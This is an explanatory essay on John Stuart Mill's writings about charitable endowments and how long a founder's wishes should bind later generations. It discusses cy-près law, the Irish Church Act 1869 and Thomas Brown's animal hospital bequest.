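# John Stuart Mill on Endowments and How Long a Founder's Intentions Should Bind

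## What endowments are and why Mill wrote about them

An endowment is money or land that someone sets aside, for ever or for a long time, to pay for a public purpose such as a school or a hospital. The English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) wrote two essays, "Corporation and Church Property" (1833) and "Endowments" (1869), on how far the giver's wishes should bind later generations. In the first he defended Parliament's power to change what an old endowment is for, and in the second he defended new endowments against Parliament, though he did not regard this as a change of mind.

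### Founders, trustees and the dead hand

Mill defined endowments near the start of the 1833 essay, reprinted in the *Essays on Economics and Society* volumes of his collected works. An endowment, or foundation (he used the words interchangeably), is money or something worth money, most commonly land, that someone has assigned to a public purpose in perpetuity or for a long period. By "public" he meant only that the purpose is not "the personal use and enjoyment of an assignable individual" or individuals, meaning people the giver could name. The definition therefore excludes a fund that pays a pension to the giver's niece but includes one that houses twelve poor widows of the parish, whoever they happen to be in a given year.

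This covers a lot, so Mill's list of examples is long. It starts with schools, hospitals and almshouses, then adds the estates of monasteries and universities, and the lands and tithes of established churches (a tithe was a tenth of farm produce, owed to the clergy). Mill also included the estates of the Corporation of London, which governed the City, and of old trade guilds such as the Fishmongers' and Mercers' Companies, because he considered them local public foundations. Hardly anyone would have disputed the hospitals, but Mill was taking a side by including church land, which many people regarded as the clergy's own property, and the estates of the City companies, which the law treated as belonging to the companies.

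The founder gives the property and decides what it is for. Because founders die, a trustee, which can be a person or a body, holds the property and spends the income. The trustee may be the legal owner but holds the property for the founder's purpose or for other people's benefit. A perpetuity is an arrangement meant to last forever. English law had long restricted perpetuities within families. A landowner could tie an estate to a line of descendants only for a moderate term after death, and when the London merchant Peter Thellusson left instructions for his fortune to accumulate for two generations, Parliament passed an Act to stop anyone from doing it again. Gifts for public purposes were exempt from these restrictions, and on the whole they still are. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, a philosophical study of giving across generations, notes that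 a charitable trust in the United States lasts indefinitely unless its founder chooses otherwise. The number of American private foundations, most of them set up to be perpetual, rose from 31,171 in 1985 to 92,990 in 2011.

Lawyers and philosophers speak of dead-hand control when a dead person's instructions govern how property is used now. "Mortmain", Old French for "dead hand", originally meant the possession of land by a corporation. Catholic Answers' *Mortmain* (2019) explains that medieval lords objected to it because it cost them money. A lord gained income or the land itself when a human tenant died without an heir, left an heir under age or committed a crime, but a monastery never died and could not commit a crime. Edward I's statute of 1279 forbade transfers of land into the dead hand, though the Crown went on granting licences for them. Mill was concerned with a later complaint,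 that a founder who knew nothing of present conditions still decides how living people must use the property.

### Betton's slaves

In a will made in February 1723, Thomas Betton left most of his estate to the Ironmongers' Company, another London guild. Betton was the founder, and the Company was his trustee. According to British History Online, he directed the Company to spend half of the income on ransoming British slaves in Turkey or Barbary, the coast of North Africa, and a quarter on Church of England charity schools in and around London. The law report of *Attorney-General v Ironmongers' Company* records that he also forbade it to reduce the capital or put the income to any other use. A century later the Company had almost nobody left to ransom, so following his instructions exactly would have meant leaving half of the income unspent for ever.

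The courts dealt with this through cy-près, a doctrine named from the Norman French for "as near as possible". When trustees can no longer carry out a charitable gift as its founder wrote it, a court may redirect the property to a purpose close to the original. In 1834 the Court of Chancery held on appeal that it had this power over the ransom money, despite Betton's prohibition. After several more hearings, the money went to charity schools, which Betton had named next in his will.

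According to a newspaper report reproduced in *Charity funding in the 19th century* (2018), the lawyers needed a complainant and found a poor sailor to lend his name to the suit. The reporter added that the country had upwards of 50,000 charities, worth about two million pounds a year, and that no more than a quarter of the money was properly applied. These figures were passed on from a courtroom and shouldn't be treated as an audit, but they give an idea of the problem reformers believed they faced.

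Cy-près survives in English law in a broader form. Under the *Charities Act 2011* a court can alter a founder's purpose when trustees cannot carry it out, and also when others already provide for it adequately, when it has become useless or harmful, or when it is no longer a suitable and effective use of the property. Whoever draws up the new scheme must consider the spirit of the gift, how close the new purpose is to the original, and what is useful in present social and economic conditions.

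A recent case shows how much can depend on a new use's closeness to the founder's purpose. In the 1920s a Mr Farrer decided to endow a fund to pay off the national debt, partly in the hope that other rich men would copy him, as the Court of Appeal's *Zedra Fiduciary Services UK Ltd v Attorney General* (2023) recounts. Not nearly enough did. Schofield Sweeney's *National debt reduced by £600 million in Court of Appeal ruling*, a law firm's note on the case, puts the fund at £600 million and the debt at some £2.3 trillion, nearly four thousand times as much. The courts accepted that the fund would never do what Farrer wanted. The trustee and the Attorney General then proposed different uses for the money, and it went towards the debt anyway.

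Mill thought that Parliament should be free, after a time, to replace an endowment's purpose even if trustees could still carry it out. This went further than the older form of the cy-près doctrine, which applied only once a purpose had failed.

### Before Mill: Turgot, Jefferson and Madison

The French economist and administrator Turgot had thought so before Mill. In *Foundation*, a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*, he wanted to discourage new foundations altogether and to let governments redirect or suppress the old ones.

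Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, made a more radical argument in a letter of 6 September 1789 to his political ally James Madison. He argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have "neither powers nor rights over it". (Usufruct is the right to use a thing and enjoy what it yields, without a right to destroy it.) On this view, an heir's title to a dead person's land comes from a law that living people maintain, and the wishes of the dead have no force of their own. Jefferson held that two generations, like two independent nations, have no law in common.

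Jefferson then worked out how long a generation lasts. He reasoned that if everybody were born on the same day and came of age together at 21, they would have about 34 years of adult life ahead of them and could bind themselves only for that long. Because real populations change every day, he turned to a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. A society with 23,994 births a year, dying at the ages in the table, would contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a debt or a law are dead, and in his opinion the debt or law lapses. He applied the rule to constitutions, and expressly to lands given in perpetuity to the church, to hospitals and to colleges, which he thought a legislature could authorise only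 for its own time.

Jefferson considered the objection that a law does not really bind the living if they can repeal it. He answered that repeal is harder than it looks, because factions take control of public councils, bribery corrupts them and representation is unequal. A law with an end date is therefore easier to manage than one that somebody has to repeal. Mill also wanted a time limit, but he did not want endowments to expire when they reached it. Instead, the state would gain the power to change an endowment's purpose, and the endowment would continue as before until the state used that power. If Jefferson was right about legislatures, many useless endowments would survive Mill's reform.

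Madison disagreed. He replied that the living have a title to the earth in its natural state, but that the dead also left improvements, which are "a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes the passage, in which Madison also argues that the living can meet this debt only by carrying out the will of the dead that came with the improvements. His point has some force for endowments. A college that accepts a founder's buildings and income is using something it would not otherwise have had, and it seems odd for the college to complain of tyranny when asked to teach what the founder paid for. But Madison's argument does not settle how long the obligation lasts.

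Lechterman finds two complaints in Jefferson's letter. One is that a founder's restrictions leave later people with less freedom in using property. The other is that they let the dead shape public life, which is unfair in a way that arises only across time. Citizens who tolerate one another's charitable projects can expect the same tolerance in return, but they can neither benefit nor harm past generations in return. Lechterman does not conclude that such gifts are illegitimate. A society may have good reasons to let people give beyond their deaths, since the practice widens what they can do with their lives and encourages them to save. These reasons do not depend on the dead having rights. He objects to the dead exerting control based on false beliefs about conditions far in the future, which puts him closer to Mill than to Jefferson.

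### The two occasions

Mill's first essay appeared in February 1833. The Reform Act of the previous year had widened the vote and redistributed seats in the House of Commons, and the first Parliament elected under it had just met. Mill thought that one of its most pressing duties was to decide what it could honestly do with the property of the Church of England and of the public corporations. Opponents called any change robbery. Mill therefore considered whether change was right before considering whether it was useful, because he held that an honest man does not calculate the profits of a theft. He also discussed existing endowments before new ones because Parliament had to deal with the existing ones, though he admitted that this reversed the logical order.

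By 1869 he considered that argument won. Parliament was considering a bill to disendow the Protestant Church in Ireland, that is, to remove its endowed property by law, and Mill observed that even the bill's opponents were proposing alternatives just as destructive of the old legal rights. The Endowed Schools Bill, which aimed to reform old school foundations, was before Parliament in the same session. He now worried about his own side, because some reformers regarded endowments as an evil in themselves and others wanted to forbid any new one that lacked a public authority's approval. He wrote that the people who had fought hardest against the old superstition would now have the task of "checking the reaction to a contrary extreme".

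Mill published the first essay anonymously in *The Jurist*, a quarterly journal of law and legislation, in the same year as an anonymous pamphlet with a blunter title, *Corporation and Church Property Resumable by the State*. He included the essay in *Dissertations and Discussions*, the collection of his periodical writings, in 1859. "Endowments" appeared under his name in the *Fortnightly Review* in April 1869 and was reprinted in 1875 in a posthumous volume of the same collection.

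Mill's 1859 reprint of the 1833 essay in *Dissertations and Discussions* is some evidence of what he still believed. In the preface, he said he had tried to remove opinions he no longer held and had otherwise left the papers as memorials of the states of mind in which he wrote them. He kept the essay's central doctrine but cut its last paragraph, which had proposed selling the land of every public trust in Great Britain and bringing the spending of the older endowments before Parliament in an annual report. It is hard to tell whether he had come to think the scheme wrong or only out of date. He also added a footnote to his old complaint that endowed bodies resented every inquiry into their affairs, saying that this was "happily now no longer so".

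Mill's fullest comment on the essay is in his *Autobiography*, and the editor's note in *Essays on Economics and Society* quotes it. He still thought the paper "a very complete discussion of the rights of the State over Foundations", and wrote that it showed both sides of his opinions. He had asserted in it that all endowments are national property, which the government may and ought to control. But he had not condemned endowments as such or proposed to spend them on the national debt, as he once would have done, and he had urged that education needs a provision that does not depend on what average parents are willing to buy. He added that later reflection had strengthened these views.

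That summary is a little too sweeping. "All endowments are national property" leaves out the time limit on which both essays depend, and in 1869 Mill himself objected to treating a recent gift that way, because "the money was not given to the State". Together, the two essays explain how long the state should uphold the instructions of a person who gave property for a public purpose, and what it still owes to that person's intention once it is free to change the use.

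## Church property in 1833: when a state may change a founder's purpose

### The founder's claim

Mill began by arguing that a state which permits endowments must leave them alone for a while, because otherwise nobody would create any. He gave two recent examples in the text printed in *Essays on Economics and Society*. The founders of London University would not have subscribed their money, and a Mr Drummond would not have endowed Oxford's professorship of political economy, if they had thought they were raising money for Parliament or the ministry of the day to spend. Mill wanted founders to have absolute control over the use of their money while this protection lasted.

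Mill thought a founder's intentions should bind for the founder's life, and after that for as long as "the foresight of a prudent man may be presumed to reach". In 1833 he said only that this should be a moderate number of years, but in 1869 he suggested fifty to a hundred. Beyond that point, he argued, obeying the founder lets the dead judge what the living need. He also doubted that obeying founders gives them what they wanted. A man who told a school in 1400 to teach from a particular book chose it for the pupils of that time, and nobody knows whether he would have kept it for another year if he had seen it fail.

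Mill supported this with a comparison to private wills. For about four centuries, English law had been restricting the power to entail land, that is, to fix who would inherit it generation after generation. The philosopher Barry Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, explains that an heir to an entailed estate could enjoy it but could not divide it or change the line of succession. Judges eventually limited this control to the lifetimes of people already living plus 21 years, or about a century in practice. Thellusson's will, which prompted Parliament's ban in 1800, would have tied up his fortune for only two generations, after which the money was to pass without restriction to a person he had specified.

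So Parliament and the judges had accepted that a man cannot know thirty years ahead how best to divide his property among his own descendants, yet they still let him decide how strangers should educate their children in five hundred years. Mill thought this was backwards, since the public has much less at stake in a private fortune, which one family will mostly spend on itself, than in money set aside for its benefit.

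The comparison is good but incomplete. Entails also kept land off the market and political power in the same families, as Lam points out, and a hospital's investments need not do either. Mill dealt with part of this by proposing that no new endowment should consist of land, so trustees would draw an annuity instead of acting as landlords. For other property he had to rely on the argument from foresight, which works better against some instructions than others, since prescribing a curriculum for ever takes much more foresight than asking that money go to the sick. The law has also changed since Mill wrote. Delaware abolished its time limit on private trusts in 1995, except for land, and other American states followed, so a lawyer there could accept Mill's comparison and conclude that both kinds of perpetuity are fine.

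Mill did not want to abolish bequests, and in *The Principles of Political Economy* he counted the power to leave property by will as part of owning it. But when a founder dictates for ever what a school must teach, he thought the law should enforce the instruction but, after an interval, make it subject to "perpetual revision" by a fitting authority.

### The people living on the money

Suppose that in 1250 a landowner gave land and tithes to support a parish priest, and that in 1833 a forty-year-old rector draws £400 a year from them. Mill thought that the landowner's claim had expired centuries earlier, but that the state had to respect the rector's life interest, which is his right to the income for as long as he lives.

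Mill's reasons were different for clergymen and for almspeople. The founder of an almshouse means to benefit its residents, so a resident owns her place for life as fully as a weaver owns the cloth he weaves. If her place carries some incidental duty, the state may release her from it but may not then stop her allowance. In a parish living, the founder pays a priest to serve the parishioners, who are the intended beneficiaries. Mill therefore regarded the rector as a trustee who also earns a wage, and an employer can ordinarily dismiss someone whose work is no longer needed.

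Custom protects the rector. Mill compared him to an army officer, who receives no promise of half-pay when he joins but knows that the army has always given it to officers it no longer employs. Withdrawing it without notice would break an implied contract. The clergy's custom was more generous, since a clergyman kept his post and his whole income until he died. The state therefore owed the rector the full £400 for life, but could ask him in return for other work suited to his station. Mill also had a political reason for protecting the rector's income, as he thought it most unwise to teach influential people that they could keep their families in comfort only by defeating reform.

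The next rector has no claim, because nobody knows who he will be. Similarly, if the government shrinks the navy, fewer boys will become midshipmen, but no particular boy loses anything he had been led to expect. In 1859 Mill noticed that this reasoning left out clergymen who were already ordained and waiting for a living. He added a footnote proposing to satisfy them by postponing the change for enough years.

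### Whether anyone is robbed

Mill's opponents replied that he would still be robbing the Church. He asked them to name the person who would lose. The clergy would keep their incomes. The laity, for whom the clergy held the property, were already losing if there was a better use for it. That left only the Church as an abstraction, apart from all its members, and Mill had no objection to taking money from an abstraction. He accepted that in law a corporation outlives its members, much as the Thames at London is still the Thames though the water has changed. But he regarded this as a rule about who succeeds to property. He wrote that "the laws of property were made for the protection of human beings," and held that Parliament may alter such rules if it compensates people whose settled expectations it upsets.

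Mill thought the Church of England had especially weak grounds to complain, because the state had taken its property from the Catholic Church at the Reformation with little or no regard for the life interests of the Catholic clergy. If the landowner of 1250 had asked for masses for his soul, Parliament had already set that purpose aside.

Mill returned to the subject in January and February 1835, when he reviewed *On National Property*, an anonymous pamphlet by the economist Nassau Senior, in two newspapers. The reviews, reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXIV* (1986), mostly quote the pamphlet with approval. Senior imagined that the government stopped appointing bishops and gave each one's revenues to hospitals when he died, and asked who would be harmed. Existing bishops would lose nothing, and posterity would gain if hospitals were the better use. Men who hoped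 to become bishops had no more right to object than junior officers have when the army cuts its senior posts. That left whoever held the right to appoint, and Senior thought the state must compensate any private person who owned that right. Mill's essay had not covered this claim, which matters in the imagined parish if the local squire owns the right to choose the rector.

### Where the money should go

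When the rector dies, Parliament may change how the endowment is used. Mill thought it should do so only on strong grounds. He wanted it to make sure first that the money is useful, and then to stay as close to the original purpose as it can without making the money much less useful.

Mill thought money left for education should stay with education, though the subjects and methods could change. He believed almsgiving increased poverty, so he wanted money left for alms to benefit the poorer classes in some other way. Church endowments should serve what he called spiritual culture, meaning people's moral and intellectual well-being. Here he drew on the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who held that the national clergy had originally been the country's learned class, responsible for educating everybody. The state could spend any surplus from church endowments on ordinary government but should be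 ready to return it to spiritual culture later. It could also borrow from an endowment to repel an invasion or avert national bankruptcy, provided it repaid the money promptly.

Mill wanted to stay close to the founder's purpose mainly because ministers who could treat endowments as general revenue would reform them whenever they were short of cash. In one bad year they could spend money that could not be replaced in centuries. He also thought that if the state casually overrode a benefactor's wishes, people would feel less secure about property in general. And if endowments are worth having, it makes sense to reward founders by keeping their gifts distinct for as long as the gifts do some good.

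English courts applying cy-près work in the opposite order. They need an occasion to interfere before they can consider whether the money could do more good elsewhere. The broader grounds now in the Charities Act 2011 come nearer to Mill's view, but the Act makes usefulness one consideration among several, where Mill put it first, and leaves the decision to a court dealing with one charity at a time. The difference would be larger in the United States. Lam imagines a university with a great deal of money for research on parapsychology and very little for research on antibiotic resistance. American law gives the university no ground for balancing the two funds, whereas Mill's Parliament could move the parapsychology money to medical research once the protected term was over.

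Mill's rule is problematic because "the original purpose" depends on how one describes it. The landowner of 1250 paid for a priest. If his purpose is described as spiritual culture, the money could support a public library, though he might have valued the sacraments more. Mill asked what the founder would probably approve if he were alive and shared, to a reasonable degree, the best ideas of the present. But reformers decide which ideas are best, so they will tend to conclude that the founder would agree with them.

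### Why keep endowments at all

Turgot would have found even this rule too respectful of founders. Mill revered him but thought he had generalised from the dreadful foundations of eighteenth-century France. Mill listed hospitals that killed more patients than they cured, and universities that censured Descartes for disagreeing with Aristotle and later Newton for disagreeing with Descartes. He blamed these evils on perpetuity, because nobody had provided for changing the foundations as needs changed. He thought a power to revise them would solve this without abolishing them.

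Mill also thought that Turgot's generation took too narrow a view of what people need from one another. They wanted to stop men from injuring each other, and beyond that left each person to buy what he could in the market. Mill replied that a market supplies what people know they want. People usually notice hunger or illness, but someone who lacks education often doesn't realize it and blames the effects on something else. So somebody has to offer good teaching before there is enough demand to pay for it.

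Adam Smith had argued that endowments reward idleness, since a teacher with a guaranteed income need not please anyone. Mill agreed that this happens when nobody checks the work. But he pointed to the endowed universities of France and Germany, where governments did check it, and said that private schools in England were mostly worse than the endowed ones. A schoolmaster who depends on fees has to please parents, and Mill thought parents were easily fooled. He called the plan of nineteen-twentieths of unendowed schools organised charlatanry. He cited no survey for that figure, which seems to be an estimate made in anger, but his argument depends only on parents often judging schools badly.

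Mill argued that even a wise government could not rely on taxes to pay for education, because taxpayers might refuse, whereas an endowment is money that never came out of their pockets. He expected people to become better judges of education and to need endowments less, but he thought good endowments would help bring about that change.

### Who gets the power

Brandon Watson's *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), a blog post about the political theorist Rob Reich's use of Mill, objects that the people who stood in Mill's way in 1833 were living clergymen, which Mill's contrast between the living and the dead tends to hide. Taking control of their endowments would move power from the clergy to politicians rather than free the living from the dead. Today the same principle might let a governing party redirect Harvard's endowment. Watson credits Mill with being open about the history of such seizures,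 but considers his argument a partisan move in a struggle over power.

Much of this is right, and Mill could accept it. He knew that living people already held the power, and he objected that they answered to nobody, because Parliament's neglect had left trustees as the only judges of whether they were doing their duty. He also limited Parliament's use of that power through the protected term, the life interests and the rule about purposes, but he left Parliament to enforce these limits against itself. A majority that wanted Harvard's money could say that the grounds were strong and the new purpose close enough, and his scheme provides no court that could overrule it.

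P. V. Smith defended the Church in *The Ethics of Disendowment*, a reply to a fellow churchman after the Welsh Disestablishment Bill of 1909. He argued that justice requires the state to treat similar institutions alike. The Church had held its property for longer than almost any other owner in the country. When the state took land for public works, it paid market value plus 10 per cent. And when an old endowment had become too large for its purpose, cy-près allowed the surplus to go only to other Church purposes, such as new parishes or pensions for elderly clergy.

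Mill had an answer to most of this. His principle covered universities and City companies as well as the Church, so it did not single out the Church. He agreed in *The Principles of Political Economy* that long possession should settle a doubtful title, but he refused to extend this to bad laws and institutions, which do their harm again every year. Smith's best point, made in passing, is that strictly speaking the Church of England owned none of its ancient endowments, because donors had given them to particular bishoprics, cathedrals and parishes. If so, the people who lose when a parish's tithes go elsewhere are real people, its parishioners. Mill had admitted in a footnote that it might be wrong to spend a local endowment on national purposes without the consent of the people it was meant for. He classed Church property as national, but the imagined parish's endowment looks local, and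 under his own footnote its inhabitants would then have a say.

Lam thinks Mill conceded too much to founders. Nobody believes that a dead person should go on voting, or that a company's founder should be able to forbid it from ever trading with Japan, and Lam sees no relevant difference between these powers and control over personal wealth. He rejects the usual defence of bequests as postponed gifts because it assumes that people still own things after they die, which is the point in dispute. He also does not think that ignoring a dead person's wishes wrongs them. Even if it did, carrying out those wishes could wrong them too. He imagines an author whose dying wish is to publish a homeopathic cure for pneumonia. The author's survivors publish the book out of respect, and hundreds of readers die. Since only the living can know what a project will do, Lam concludes that they should carry it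 out if it is good for them, and that the founder's wishes give them no additional reason to do so.

Mill agreed with much of this. He wrote in 1833 that he knew of no moral duties except to living beings, "either present or to come". The protected term exists to encourage people to give and to allow an unpopular idea time to prove itself, so it does not depend on a right of the dead. Lam says the living will keep up a good project for their own sake, but Mill thought people usually recognise what is good for them after they have seen it for a long time, and seldom before. Lam briefly considers the argument from incentives and answers that perpetual foundations achieve less than foundations with an end date. That is evidence against perpetuity, which Mill also opposed, but it does not show that a founder's instructions should lapse at death.

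### The Irish Church Act

In Ireland, Parliament tried something close to Mill's terms. The Church of Ireland was Protestant in a mostly Catholic country and was the country's largest landlord, with some 11,000 tenants, according to the Public Record Office of Northern Ireland's guide *The Commissioners Church Temporalities in Ireland* (2025). In the 1835 pamphlet, Senior had proposed reducing the church's property to what Protestants needed and spending the rest on educating the whole people. Mill thought any rational person who accepted the state's right to act would agree.

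The *Irish Church Act 1869* gave each bishop and incumbent his full net income for life, as long as he continued his duties or was too old or ill to do so. Permanent curates, parish clerks and sextons received the same protection. Other curates could get a single payment of up to £600. Private owners of the right to appoint a clergyman received compensation, as Senior had recommended, but the Crown and public bodies did not. History Ireland's *Disestablishment* adds that the Church kept its cathedrals and the churches in use free of charge. Mill would have let the state release the clergy from their old duties, but the Act required most of them to keep working for the Church to receive their money.

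The *Irish Church Act 1869*, as reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, also let a clergyman exchange his annuity for a lump sum, which went to a new body representing the Church. That body took over paying him and could keep for Church purposes whatever was left after it had reached a settlement with him. So compensation that Mill had justified by the claims of living individuals also gave the Church capital.

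Viscount Monck, one of the commissioners in charge, gave the results to the House of Lords in May 1874, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The commissioners had fixed 6,204 annuities, and 5,765 of the holders had exchanged them. Monck took this as a sign that the terms were fair, since nobody had to accept. But the Act also paid a 12 per cent bonus in any diocese where three-quarters of the clergy took the offer, which must have encouraged acceptance. He also said that several people had gone to arbitration over the value of their land and all had won. Monck took this as proof that the commissioners had not been too generous, but it also suggests that some of their valuations were too low.

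Honouring the claims of living people cost more than the government had expected. The table compares Monck's figures with the estimates that the prime minister, William Gladstone, gave the Commons in March 1869, also in Hansard.

| | Gladstone's estimate, 1869 | Monck's figures, 1874 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the property | £16.0 million | £16.7 million |
| Life interests of clergy and lay officers of the Church | £6.3 million | £8.6 million |
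| All charges | £8.65 million | £11.6 million |
| Surplus | about £7.5 million | £5.2 million |

Life interests took about half of the property and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the rise in charges. They also delayed the surplus, because the commissioners had borrowed heavily to pay the lump sums. Monck expected them to need another seventeen and a half years to clear the debt. Mill's terms were therefore workable, but a government that adopted them to raise money would have had to wait many years for it.

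Parliament followed Mill's rule about purposes less closely. The Irish Statute Book's *Irish Church Act, 1869* assigned the surplus mainly to "the relief of unavoidable calamity and suffering", which was useful but far from spiritual culture. Parliament later changed course in a way Mill would probably have liked. The Irish Statute Book's *Intermediate Education (Ireland) Act, 1878* set aside up to £1 million for secondary education, and the *National School Teachers (Ireland) Act, 1879* set aside up to £1.3 million for teachers' pensions. The teachers' money was still a debt in March 1888. According to Hansard, the chancellor of the exchequer told the Commons that month that the Irish Land Commission, which had taken over the Church property, was paying 3 per cent interest on the debt out of the Church revenues.

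## The animal hospital and the endowed schools in 1869: why new endowments should be left alone for a time

### Fitch's proposal

One of the reformers Mill answered in "Endowments" was J. G. Fitch, a school inspector who had done much to expose the abuses of endowments. In *Fraser's Magazine* in January 1869, Fitch had argued that the law should leave people free to will their money to one another but forbid them to give any to public objects except through a recognised body under public control. He thought education and poor relief needed organisation and fixed principles, and that private persons were tampering with them.

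Mill replied that this reason proves too much, because if private persons must not tamper with education, then nobody may open a school, or spend money on the poor in his own lifetime, without permission. He was sure that Fitch didn't intend this. But he thought that bad principles usually become established through people who want only one of their consequences, and that this principle would give whoever had a majority in Parliament a monopoly of education and charity. He compared a private founder to the religious dissenters who built their own chapels. They "tampered" with the country's religion only by competing with it.

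Mill wanted this competition partly for the sake of minorities, because a majority is likely to neglect their share in the public interest. He also thought nobody can tell beforehand whether a new sort of school or hospital will work. "Trial alone can decide," he wrote, so the law should let an experiment run until the trial is complete. A single authority would tend to use the same means everywhere, leaving nothing to compare them with.

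Most people would have accepted the argument from experiment for living donors. Mill saw no reason to stop at death, since the law let a man leave money to his friends. But he passed quickly over the fact that a living donor can watch the experiment and change it or stop paying, while a dead one has fixed the design in advance. So the argument works best for founders who leave their trustees some discretion, and for the rest it depends heavily on the time limit.

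### The protected term

Mill left open whether the protected term should be fifty years or a hundred, and he thought it might vary with the kind of endowment. He expected either to be long enough, in many cases, for a good but unfamiliar practice to become customary and no longer need the founder's money. If the practice was bad, its supporters would have had a chance to try it, and the attempt would at least have made the majority defend its own habits.

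Mill's argument leaves out practices that are good but never become popular. A small religious community may need its school fund as much after a hundred years as it did at the start, but by then Mill's rule lets the majority decide how to use the fund. Mill would presumably have told the members to endow the school again, but they may not have the money.

Mill held that during the term, the state should not ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. It could override a founder only when carrying out the gift would be "a clear and positive public mischief". He also wanted the state to stop founders from tying up land and to refuse gifts for illegal purposes. He added that the purpose must be *definitely* illegal, because the common law had vague formulas that let judges strike down almost anything they disliked.

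His example of a mischievous gift was the dole, a handout to the poor of a particular place, which he thought could demoralise a whole neighbourhood. He thought the state should still use the money to benefit the people the founder had in mind, for instance by spending it on a school for children. According to Hansard, the House of Lords debated this in July 1869, when the Bishop of London proposed an amendment to let commissioners turn doles into school funds without the trustees' consent. The Marquess of Salisbury answered that education was a good thing but eating was a better, and that if unearned money demoralised the poor, it might be asked what it did to noble lords. The bishop withdrew his amendment. Mill wanted the state to use its power over harmful gifts with great reserve, but Salisbury's speech shows that the harm in doles was a matter of opinion, and a majority that sincerely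 thinks an unpopular gift harmful could use the same exception.

In the 1869 essay, Mill lets the state modify or entirely change the purpose at its discretion once the term ends, provided the new purpose is permanent. This sounds looser than his 1833 rule, under which the state needed strong grounds and had to stay as near to the founder's purpose as usefulness allowed. The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments*, published the same week as the 1869 essay, still described him as opposed to moving money further from its original purpose than efficiency required. That is a fair summary of the 1833 essay, but he does not set that limit in the 1869 one.

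The two rules are mostly compatible. In 1869 Mill described how far the state's power extends, and in 1833 he had also advised Parliament on how to use it. A legislature may be entitled to turn a hospital fund into a library fund and still be foolish to do so. But he became stricter on one point. In 1833 he would have let the state spend a surplus from Church endowments on ordinary government if it stood ready to return the money later. In 1869 he ruled out current expenses, so that a government short of cash would have no reason to turn to endowments. In both essays he worried about what ministers might do in a bad year, and the later rule is simpler to enforce.

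### Thomas Brown's animal hospital

Mill's main example was a bequest that newspapers were mocking. Thomas Brown, who had lived in Dublin and London, left £20,000 to the University of London for an institution to study and cure the diseases of quadrupeds and birds useful to man. AIM25's *University of London Brown Animal Sanatory Institution*, an archive catalogue entry, dates the bequest to 1852. Brown attached many conditions, as Vauxhall History's *The Brown Institute for Animals* explains. The university had nineteen years to set up the institution within a mile of Westminster, Southwark or Dublin, or the money would go to Trinity College Dublin for professorships of languages.

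Mill agreed that a university was the wrong trustee for an animal hospital. But he thought the hospital was an excellent idea, even from the point of view of someone who cared nothing for animals, because many animals were valuable and studying their diseases was bound to help explain human ones. A man willing to spend his money this way "is not born once in several centuries", he wrote, and when one appeared the public jeered at him. Mill took the jeering as evidence of what would happen if gifts were valid only when the majority approved of their purposes.

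Mill also wrote that Brown's bequest might not be allowed to take effect, but it had survived a court challenge twelve years earlier. A-LAW's *The Legal meaning of Charity* (2023) cites *London University v Yarrow* (1857), in which the gift counted as charitable because a hospital for useful animals was clearly of use to mankind. That reasoning would hardly help a founder whose purpose the judges could see no use in.

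The university let the fund grow to about £33,800 and opened the Brown Institution in south London in July 1871, shortly before the nineteen years ended. The law of mortmain prevented the university from buying land with the bequest, so a donor and the first superintendent, John Burdon-Sanderson, paid for the site. By 1891 the hospital had treated nearly 50,000 animals, most of them dogs and horses.

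The laboratory became more famous than the hospital. Wilson (1979), in *The Brown Animal Sanatory Institution*, judges that its best years were probably 1884 to 1895, when Victor Horsley and then Charles Sherrington ran it. Horsley removed the thyroid glands of monkeys, cats and dogs. The adult monkeys died of myxoedema after six or seven weeks. Swiss surgeons had seen the same condition in patients after goitre operations, and Horsley's results showed that removing the gland was the wrong treatment for goitre. He also campaigned to have dogs muzzled. Rabies killed 26 people in London in 1885. After the authorities ordered muzzling and destroyed strays, the Institution received no rabid animals in 1887. The disease returned when they suspended the order and almost disappeared when they reimposed it.

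Mill's prediction about human medicine was therefore right, but it is less clear that Brown got what he wanted. Apart from the work on rabies and an anthrax vaccine, Wilson finds few notable investigations into animal diseases. The superintendents were all medical men, there were hardly any veterinary researchers to hire, and nobody yet had the techniques to study most viruses. According to Citizendium's *Brown Institution*, the emphasis had begun to move towards human health before the institution opened. Researchers there also experimented on living animals, and the protests helped bring about a royal commission in 1875 and the Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876.

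Mill designed the protected term to restrain the state, but in this case Brown's own trustees and their staff moved away from Brown's purpose. Mill also wanted the law to stop trustees from stealing or misusing funds. A rule against a gradual change of interest is much harder to write, particularly when the people responsible are doing valuable work.

The hospital declined because cars replaced London's horses and blocks of flats that banned pets replaced private houses. Citizendium puts the number of cases at under 1,000 a year by 1939, when the hospital closed after its veterinary assistant left for the army. Flying bombs destroyed the buildings in July 1944, and the university decided not to rebuild. Dividing the fund between London and Trinity College Dublin then took twenty-five years of legal argument, and AIM25 records that London's share paid for a fellowship in veterinary pathology.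 Brown's plan thus stayed workable for about seventy years after the hospital opened, well within Mill's range.

Mill's other example was Cornell University, which had opened in 1868. As he understood it, every student there had to work with his hands for his living. He doubted that the university would have got past the planning stage if it had needed a government's approval. The example was awkward, because the New York legislature had chartered Cornell and given it the state's share of a federal land grant. The university has flourished, but the eccentric part of the plan, compulsory manual labour, did not last.

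Two cases prove very little, especially since Mill chose them. He didn't list odd endowments that achieved nothing, and The Spectator expected there to be plenty. Brown's money might also have achieved much less if the university hadn't happened to appoint Horsley and Sherrington. The hospital does show that the public can laugh at a good idea, so a rule like Fitch's would lose some good ideas. Nobody has measured whether this loss would be greater than the waste the rule would prevent.

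### Are lasting foundations good at experiment?

The political theorist Rob Reich, whom Watson criticised for his use of Mill, makes a modern version of this argument in *Just Giving* (2018), where he calls it the discovery argument. A company has to satisfy its customers and investors fairly soon, and a politician has to satisfy voters. A foundation doesn't answer to any of these groups, so it can pay for a risky social experiment that may take decades to show results. If the experiment works, a government can adopt it for everybody.

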